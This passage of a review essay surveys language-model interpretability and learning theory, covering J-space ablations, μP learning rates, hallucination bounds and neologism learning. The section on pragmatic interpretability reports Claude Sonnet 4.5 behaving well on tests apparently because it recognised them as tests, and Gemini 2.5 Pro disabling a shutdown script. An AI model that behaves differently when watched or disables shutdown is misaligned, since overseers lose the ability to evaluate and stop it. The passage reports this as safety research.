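The researchers also tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen kinds of task while removing the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for any word the model was about to output. The model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, classifying the sentiment of a text, finding answers in a passage and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Its score dropped to nearly zero on the questions with an unstated middle step. Its summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and cipher decoding became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

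Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results, because a model that has already written down a result such as 42 doesn't have to store it there.

These results make "in the J-space" more useful than an ordinary label, because researchers can use it to tell which changes will affect which tasks. But it is hard to say in advance which tasks those are. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell below Haiku's. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and concede that the division isn't always intuitive. They suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever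 survives, but then researchers couldn't use the word to predict which tasks will survive.

They did make one bold prediction, that training a model on what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. This should happen if the model's unspoken reasoning uses the same representations as its speech. They tested the prediction with an experiment that a list of features would not have suggested. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly, and "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

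The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, unless researchers extend it. It also returns mostly noise for the first third of the layers, where there may be nothing to read or the lens may not work. Nearly all the published evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own Claude models, though the company has released code that others can run on open models.

### A term borrowed from neuroscience

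"Global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, specialised parts of the brain do most of their work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the parts can read. Gurnee and colleagues use the term only for what the J-space does, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

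Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, accept several parallels in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026): the contents are few and reportable, and many parts of the network can use them. They also see a human parallel in Claude's wrong account of how it adds, since people too have limited access to their own mental processes and sometimes invent explanations for what they did.

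They also list several differences. A person can hold three or four items in mind, far fewer than 25 words, although later analysis suggested that the 25 words usually express about six ideas. Under the theory, the brain should have dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else. Brain activity circulates and sustains itself, but a transformer processes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last. The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, which the draft they first read had not shown.

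Gurnee and colleagues then tested that last point. They fed Sonnet 4.5 a blend of two country names instead of a single name. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, close to where the lens starts to return sensible words, the activations jumped to one country or the other.

The commentary led to another experiment, modelled on tests in which people have to suppress an automatic response. Each prompt hinted at a country, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. In some prompts the model had to name that country, and in others it had to name a different one. Removing the country's direction from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to name the hinted country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the role of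 the prefrontal cortex.

The researchers who proposed the theory call it remarkably useful for understanding language models. They have a reason to favor their own theory, but the experiments support them to some extent. Researchers used the borrowed term to decide what to look for, and they found some of it. The expectations that failed were mostly about the brain's physical structure, and anyone applying the term to a transformer should probably drop those.

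### Whether to aim for full understanding

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead pick problems that matter for safety, choose a measurable task to stand in for each, and use the simplest method that works.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no bad behaviour on some of the company's tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations for detecting tests. When they subtracted it, bad behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler ones.

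Another of the team's examples did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a line giving shutdown priority, the model complied every time. This was a real explanation that led to a correct prediction, and it took almost no work.

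Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, defended the older aim that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would immediately show that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change.

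Gao thinks the ambitious programme can measure its progress too. One test replaces a feature's activations with those its written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another removes everything outside a proposed circuit. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

Gao's best evidence is that circuits have got smaller. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. That is over 1,500 channels, and the circuit left out the non-attention half of each layer. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team got these circuits by training new models with very few connections,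 so the comparison is not quite fair. Gao guesses that the technique could extend to existing models. His next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to a single question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated it. The reader asked how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if its goal is anything less than that. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

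The two programmes are probably less opposed than they seem in the debate. The DeepMind team accepts a correct prediction about a model as a suitable task, and Gao wants stricter tests. But the choice between them matters for someone who wants an analytical model, because the pragmatic approach can produce many small explanations, such as the one about Gemini's instructions, without producing a common vocabulary.

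### The claim that neurons are legible after all

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that challenges the original reason for using sparse autoencoders. He argues that most neurons have one main function, and that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence as showing that neurons were arbitrary mixtures.

A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He also describes neurons in language models that start by responding to one pattern and add related ones during training, such as "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". He calls this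 recursive generalization. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes an essay in which Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that roughly 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

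Two estimates of the share of interpretable neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, measure different things. In 2023 Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of its 307,200 neurons. He now puts the figure at about 70 per cent, based on a random sample of 500, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, the 2023 project counted a neuron only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in its activation, and 5,203 passed. The new figure counts neurons that seem to have one main meaning, and a neuron could easily meet that standard but fail the 2023 one. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

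According to IBTimes UK, Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and said the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. He also worries that the account may be incomplete, since a neuron whose main role is known could have another role in combination with other neurons. The dispute doesn't affect the finding that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored more features than they had dimensions. A language model could have mostly readable neurons and still keep overlapping features in the lists that pass between its layers, where the J-space directions are.

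If Cammarata is right, researchers would have a fixed set of parts that doesn't depend on an autoencoder's random starting values, which would be a considerable advance. They could check how well the labels capture what the neurons do by applying Gao's first test to Qwen3-32B. They would write a description of each neuron, replace the neuron's activations with those the description predicts, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

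## Can mathematics derive what a model will do?

Even if researchers labelled every neuron in a language model, they would have to start again with the next one. Some theorists hope to avoid this by deriving a trained model's properties from its network design, data and training algorithm, all of which developers know before training begins, much as a physicist derives a pendulum's period from its length and gravity. So far, these theorists have derived some useful facts about training and a few about behaviour, such as how often a model should get birthdays wrong.

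### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that deal with forces and motion. They see complexity rather than opacity as the main obstacle because researchers can record everything that happens during training, but billions of parameters affect one another in ways that depend on the training settings and the data. They give five kinds of evidence that simple regularities exist all the same:

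| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| People can solve some simplified networks exactly | Networks without thresholds learn the strongest patterns in their data first | The hydrogen atom |
| Very large networks are simpler in some ways | In an infinitely wide network, one can describe the neurons as a population and ignore individual ones | The ideal gas |
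| Simple formulas fit some overall measurements | Scaling laws for the loss | Hooke's law for springs |
| Researchers can separate the effects of different training settings | The best learning rate for a narrow network also works for a wide one, after rescaling | The Reynolds number, which predicts when a flow becomes turbulent |
| Very different networks have things in common | Similar internal representations | Different materials that behave alike at a phase transition |

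Another of their empirical laws has a short derivation. Suppose a network had one parameter, x, and its loss was ½sx², a valley with curvature s. Each step of gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts the slope, sx, multiplied by the learning rate η, which turns x into (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further up the other side. Real networks have many parameters, but when researchers trained several of them on all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and stayed there. Theorists can explain in some detail why the curvature stops at this value, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

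Learning mechanics would mostly make predictions like this one, about overall statistics of the training process, representations, final weights and performance. Simon and colleagues want it to start from a description of training itself and make numerical predictions that experiments can test, with stated limits on where it applies. They don't want it to describe everything, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from mechanistic interpretability, so it would not by itself explain why a model refused a particular request.

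### Learning rates for wider networks

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A rate that is too low wastes computing power, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Developers can try many rates on a small network but not on one that costs millions to train. With the usual settings, the best rate falls as a network's layers get wider (contain more units), so a rate that suits a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

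A method called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, corrects for this. Each unit multiplies its C inputs by C weights and adds up the results. The weights are random at the start, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel and the total grows only as √C. A training step changes the weights in a way that follows the inputs, so the changes mostly add up instead of cancelling, and their total grows as C. To keep the effect of a step the same in a wider network, one has to make the change in each weight smaller in proportion to C. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the size of the change is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the rule is:

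η = η_base/m

Here m is how many times wider the new network is, and η_base is the best learning rate for the narrow one. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, a network with a width of 4,096 needs 0.01/16, or 0.000625.

In experiments on transformers of different widths, the best base learning rate stayed nearly constant under this rule. Several developers of open models have used versions of it, and configuration files suggest that xAI used one for Grok-2. A proof came later, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), which describes the earlier justifications as heuristic and defines transfer as the best rate approaching a constant above zero as width grows. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

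The rule seems to work in practice for a different reason from the one in the derivation. The derivation implies that a 1 per cent change in a layer's weights changes its output by much more than 1 per cent, and by even more in wider layers. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this effect while training language models and found that it was present only briefly at the start. Soon a 1 per cent change in the weights changed the output by about 1 per cent at every width, so wide networks no longer needed smaller relative changes.

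Developers usually combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Over time, the relative size of the changes becomes proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. If developers divide η by m and leave λ alone, wide networks keep getting smaller relative changes, as the derivation recommends, but the best learning rate transfers poorly in long runs. If they also multiply λ by m, the product ηλ stays the same, the relative changes become equal across widths, and the learning rate transfers well. Following the derivation throughout training therefore gives the worse result. Kosson and colleagues found that a longer warm-up, a period of low learning rate at the start of training, could largely replace the rule.

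*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that the method mainly helps early in training and needs adjustments to weight decay after that. Transfer can also fail when the model's design changes. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that learning rates did not transfer in one variant of the transformer until the researchers rescaled its settings. It also notes disagreement about whether rates transfer from shallow networks to deep ones.

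### Deriving the scaling exponents

Theorists have had less success with the exponents in scaling laws, which they still can't reliably predict in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues consider predicting them a decisive test of any theory of scaling. Some researchers attribute the exponents to the number of dimensions in the data, others to superposition, and others to how often text requires each skill.

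Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a direct attempt for the exponent that governs data. They use two statistics of the text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls when one can see more of the preceding tokens. If H_n is the uncertainty that remains after seeing n tokens, and H_∞ is what would remain after seeing any number, then roughly:

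H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^−γ

The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the one in the Chinchilla formula.) In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation is stronger than that:

n^−β > P^−1/2, so n < P^(1/(2β))

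More training text therefore lets the model use more of the preceding tokens. Putting the longest usable distance into the first formula gives the loss L:

L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

If γ were 0.3 and β were 0.75, the exponent would be 0.2. A hundred times as much text would then let the model use context from about 22 times as far back and would remove 60 per cent of the avoidable loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and as 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers on different amounts of each. The loss fell at close to the predicted rate, especially when the models had long contexts. They had to use trained transformers to measure γ, because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly. The prediction still isn't circular, because γ describes how the error changes with context length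 in one trained model, while the theory predicts how the loss changes with the amount of training text.

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns nearly everything it can from nearby tokens, so the loss depends mainly on how many preceding tokens it can use. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. Their theory also applies only when lack of data, rather than model size, limits performance. The two collections are tiny compared with commercial training sets. Still, the theory replaces a fitted exponent with two measurable properties of text, providing a kind of theory of data that researchers have lacked.

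### Why models invent birthdays

Researchers can't tell from a formula for the loss which answers will be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum rate for hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

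They connect generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether statements are valid. In a hypothetical test, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random from a list of E plausible errors. We can use a language model to judge them by accepting every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/E.

Suppose the model accepts a tenth of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Now suppose the model also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, which here means that low-probability statements are as common in its output as in the training text, about a tenth of its output must consist of statements it would reject. Valid statements can fill only a small part of that tenth, because each has a probability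 of at most 1/E and there are few of them compared with the errors. Nearly all the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives:

error rate in output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by raising or lowering all the probabilities above 1/E together.

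A person's name gives almost no clue to their birthday, so a model can only guess the date if it is missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of any further birthday statements should be about people whose birthday isn't in the text. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

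The exact bound subtracts some corrections. For N training examples it is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once. If s is 20 per cent and there are a billion examples and no miscalibration, the two remaining corrections are each about half a percentage point, and the minimum error rate is 18.9 per cent. With 100,000 examples, the second correction alone is 33 points, more than s itself, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to s, so the bound for this kind of fact can't be much higher.

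An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or the answer "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), that version showed that a calibrated model's rate of false facts is roughly the probability of facts missing from its training data.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, and they expect real models to do worse because real training text contains some. They also discuss errors with other causes. A program that predicts each word from the previous two can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time on an equal mix of sentences about women and men. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly by spelling out the word.

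The bound doesn't apply to most of the chatbots that people use, because later training can make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" need never hallucinate. For chatbots, Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation, which is that benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess could only help. They propose stating a penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, then a model with a probability p of being right should answer only if

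p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 90 per cent. Developers could test this explanation by training otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules and comparing how often they admit ignorance. The bound itself needs a different test, on a pretrained model with published training text in which researchers can count how often each birthday appears.

### Memorising or generalising from a prompt

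In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads are part of the mechanism, but researchers can't predict from their existence alone when a model will use the examples and when it will fall back on what it memorised in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derived an answer for small transformers trained on artificial tasks.

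In one task, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the transformer has to predict the next ball. It could memorise, by assuming that the balls come from one of the training urns and working out which, or generalise, by assuming that the urn could contain any mixture and relying on the balls drawn so far. Suppose there were only two training urns, one 20 per cent red and the other 90 per cent red. After five red balls in ten draws, the memorising strategy gives red a 24 per cent chance on the next draw, because the first urn is much more likely to have produced that result. The generalising strategy gives red a 50 per cent chance.

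Memorising produces a lower loss on the training urns, but it is more complex because the network has to store every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two considerations using Bayes' rule:

ln(odds of memorising) = c·N^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, and ΔK is a penalty for the extra complexity of memorising. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. They fit three constants. Two of them, a and c, control how fast the evidence from training builds up, and the third, inside ΔK, controls how much complexity counts. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by these odds.

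Early in training, the complexity penalty is the larger term and the network should generalise. Later the evidence outweighs the penalty and the network should switch to memorising. The switch comes when the two terms are equal:

N = (ΔK/(c·ΔL))^(1/(1−a))

If a were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the network take four times as long to switch. Adding urns raises this ratio, so the time to switch should grow faster than the number of urns.

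The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, including in conditions that the researchers had not used to fit its constants. On a task of fitting linear relationships, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. The switching times also grew as predicted, although the last two switches came late. The formula also implied that transformers trained on enough different tasks would drift slowly towards memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues found this drift, contrary to an earlier claim that such transformers only move closer to generalising.

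This is close to an analytical model of a transformer's behaviour, since three fitted numbers and two short formulas replace the weights. But the researchers designed the tasks, so they could write down both strategies in advance. A commercial model that translates a sentence after seeing three examples might combine dozens of strategies that nobody has identified. The measure of complexity is also crude, as Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge, because a strategy that needs little code may still be hard for a transformer to carry out.

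### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Other researchers have studied which tasks are easy for a transformer. Suppose a developer trains one on strings of up to 50 symbols and tests it on strings of 150. On some tasks it does about as well as it did on the shorter strings, and on others its accuracy collapses. The difference has little to do with how hard the tasks seem to people.

C-RASP is a small programming language that researchers designed to capture what transformers can do on inputs of any length. A C-RASP program can count how many of the symbols so far meet some condition, add counts together and compare them. For example, it can check whether a string has more a's than b's by counting each and comparing the totals. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved, under an idealised account of training, that if a C-RASP program can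 perform a task, transformers trained on short inputs will also perform it on longer ones.

Small details can determine whether a task has a C-RASP program. For example, the basic version of C-RASP has no program that checks whether a string made up only of a's has an even length. There is one if the program can also use each symbol's position, because the position of the last symbol gives the answer. Position doesn't help with parity, the similar task of checking whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, since the 1s could be anywhere. A machine with one bit of memory could do this by flipping the bit at every 1, yet researchers have long found parity difficult for transformers.

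A transformer can in principle solve some tasks that have no C-RASP program, but *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that the transformer would need more or larger parameters as the inputs got longer. If training favours simpler solutions, it will probably find one that works only for the lengths in the training data. The paper uses this to explain why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on FlipFlop, a task in which they must recall the most recently stored bit.

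*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a fast procedure that takes any yes-or-no task a machine with a fixed number of states can do and decides whether the task has a C-RASP program. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained on tasks with such programs reliably handled much longer inputs than they had seen in training, while their accuracy on longer inputs collapsed for the other tasks.

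So anyone with an exact definition of such a task can make a yes-or-no prediction, before training a transformer, about whether it will cope with longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that the guarantee concerns an endless series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, whereas a developer trains one transformer up to some fixed length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but adds that no algorithm can calculate, for every task, how long the training inputs need to be. For some restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of examples a transformer needs has an upper limit, but that limit grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the task. Most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as summarising a contract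 twice as long as usual, has no exact definition.

### Predicting the shape of the activations

Theorists have also predicted what a network will represent internally. Suppose a machine has three hidden states. At each step it outputs a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its state, and then may change state. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to track how likely each state is. If the three states seem equally likely, and a symbol appears that the first state produces 80 per cent of the time and the others each produce 10 per cent of the time, the observer's probabilities for the state that produced it become 80, 10 and 10 per cent.

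Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point inside a triangle. For some machines, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole. Predicting the machine's output as well as possible requires keeping track of these probabilities, so one might expect a transformer trained on the output to contain the same pattern.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a test of this. The researchers trained a transformer on the output of such a machine and recorded its activations in the residual stream, the lists of numbers that pass between layers. They then fitted a linear projection of these activations onto a flat surface to match the calculated points, and the result closely resembled the predicted fractal. A linear projection has few adjustable numbers compared with the number of points, so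 fitting alone is unlikely to explain such a detailed match.

Researchers have to interpret the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary after they get it. Here they knew what to look for before they examined the network, because they had built the machine that produced the data. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary writing, which would have to include, for example, the writer's purpose and what the writer has already said. Board games are in between, since the moves determine the hidden state, such as the position that researchers found inside the Othello network. A natural next test would be text whose hidden states are partly known, such as written descriptions of a game.

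### Objections to a mathematical theory

Simon and colleagues reply to people who doubt that a theory of neural networks is possible or worth the effort. Some doubters complain that decades have passed without a theory. Simon and colleagues answer partly that large networks are recent, and add that many physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the field. The dates of recent results partly support this reply, since the hallucination bound, the C-RASP guarantee and the formula for in-context learning all come from 2023 or later. But each result answers a narrow question about one behaviour. It isn't clear that they are steps towards a single theory, and they are better evidence that theorists will explain more behaviours one at a time.

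Others say that the networks theorists can analyse are too primitive to reveal much about language models. Simon and colleagues agree that working up to language models will take a long time, but they expect theories of smaller pieces to be useful in the meantime, for example by providing rules for training settings, better training algorithms and methods for tracing a model's output to its training data. The learning-rate rule does save developers a lot of computing power, but it doesn't help them predict what the trained model will output. Kosson and colleagues also showed that a rule can be useful even when the usual explanation for it is mostly wrong. These practical benefits are a good reason to fund the work, but they give little reason to expect a theory of behaviour.

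Another worry is that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain the behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues reply that neural networks need a physics, a biology and a psychology, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology that connects the other two. This reply largely concedes that learning mechanics can't explain that behaviour on its own, and it depends on interpretability researchers completing their part. Kalai and colleagues' work suggests a better reply. They used the training objective to explain why models state false birthdays, without describing any weights, much as McCoy and colleagues did for letter counting. This approach works when a behaviour follows from the objective and a simple fact about the data, but nobody knows how many behaviours do.

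AI systems might work out the theory before people can. Simon and colleagues give three reasons for people to work on it anyway: theory is already useful, people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI working alone, and people will need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems. The second reason is a guess about how quickly AI will improve, and they give no evidence for it. The third is stronger because it applies whoever finds the theory. If an AI system derived the scaling exponents, people could check its predictions against measured exponents, but they would also have to follow the derivation to know when it might stop working.

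## Can new words or a model's own descriptions fill the gap?

Most explanations of language models use existing words, such as "belief", or labels that researchers attach to parts they find inside the network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this vocabulary isn't enough and that researchers should coin new words, or neologisms. Other researchers keep ordinary English and try to get descriptions from the models themselves.

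Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016, for example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished expert players. AlphaGo may have detected a pattern on the board that nobody had named. If models have many concepts like that, and lack some of ours, understanding them is partly a problem of communication.

A useful word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reused. No language has a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one person's table, because nobody would use it twice, and a listener learns almost nothing from a word as general as "thing". Hewitt and colleagues consider a full list of a network's activations too specific in the same way, and a record of its outputs too general. They want words in between, like "fork" in chess, which players use for any move that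 attacks two pieces at once.

They also think a new word would keep researchers from seeing human concepts where there are none. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activation roughly matched how positive a piece of text was, and people called it the sentiment neuron. A made-up name would have reminded people that the network's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has examined.

### Teaching a model a new word

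The list of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary is the token's embedding. To teach a neologism, researchers add a new token w, give it a starting embedding E_w, and write prompts that use it, such as "Give me a w answer". For each prompt x they supply a preferred reply y_c and a rejected reply y_r. They then adjust E_w to make a loss L(x, y_c, y_r) small on average, and leave every other parameter alone. One common choice is

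L = −ln σ(β·Δ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here Δ is how much training has raised ln(p(y_c)/p(y_r)), the log of how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, and β is a setting. At the start Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the preferred reply ten times as likely relative to the other, the loss falls to 0.10. (Hewitt and colleagues used a variant of a related loss.)

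Only the new word's embedding changes, so the model responds exactly as before to any prompt without that word. Users can also combine the word with ordinary ones, as in "extremely w" or "not w".

Hewitt and colleagues tested a new word for keeping to a length on Gemma, an open Google model. When they asked for replies of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never stayed within the range. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word, many replies did.

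They trained a second word to make replies more varied, and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random has a 69 per cent chance of finding the number within ten guesses (1 − (8/9)^10). Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20 per cent even after 100 guesses. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer to find the number.

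The third word was meant to carry a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored several of its own replies to each question, and the researchers trained a word for "good" with the highest-scoring reply as the preferred one and the lowest as the rejected one. They then used the word to ask for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" replies, which Gemma scored at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. The gap is small, partly because Gemma mostly gives 4s. But when they asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to provide one, although they hadn't trained the word with "not". Refusals were often the replies Gemma had scored lowest, so the word did reveal something about its standards.

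### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked a model to define the new words it had learned. They taught the small model Gemma-3-4B seven words, each from 2,100 examples of replies with a particular property, such as being short or flattering the user. The examples included no definitions. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma's answer was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

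A model could easily invent a definition, so the researchers put each one in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the replies changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap that closes between Gemma's ordinary replies and the training examples:

| Property of the replies | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
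| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words, but they may not show that Gemma had learned what the words meant. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Those questions contained the new word in the form that triggers the behaviour, so Gemini could have described the behaviour in the answers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

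The 127 per cent for wrong answers shows another weakness of the test. The suggestions in that description included replying with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but the training examples were presumably wrong answers in normal sentences. A description can therefore produce the measured behaviour and still be a poor account of what the word stands for.

In an early experiment, researchers taught Gemma a new word for single-sentence answers and then asked it for ten synonyms. Its list included "lack". They took this for a mistake but tried "Give me a lack answer" anyway. The average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to the length of the training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been taught the new word, also responded to "lack", and its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only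 synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, "lack" matched the terse style of the new word better than a plain request for one sentence did. The summary also says that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

New words or a model's own descriptions can help only if people are able to learn machine concepts. The best evidence that they can comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions associated with particular plans. They kept the directions that another program could learn to use and that held information missing from human games, then found chess positions that illustrated each one.

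Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and afterwards tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

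| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

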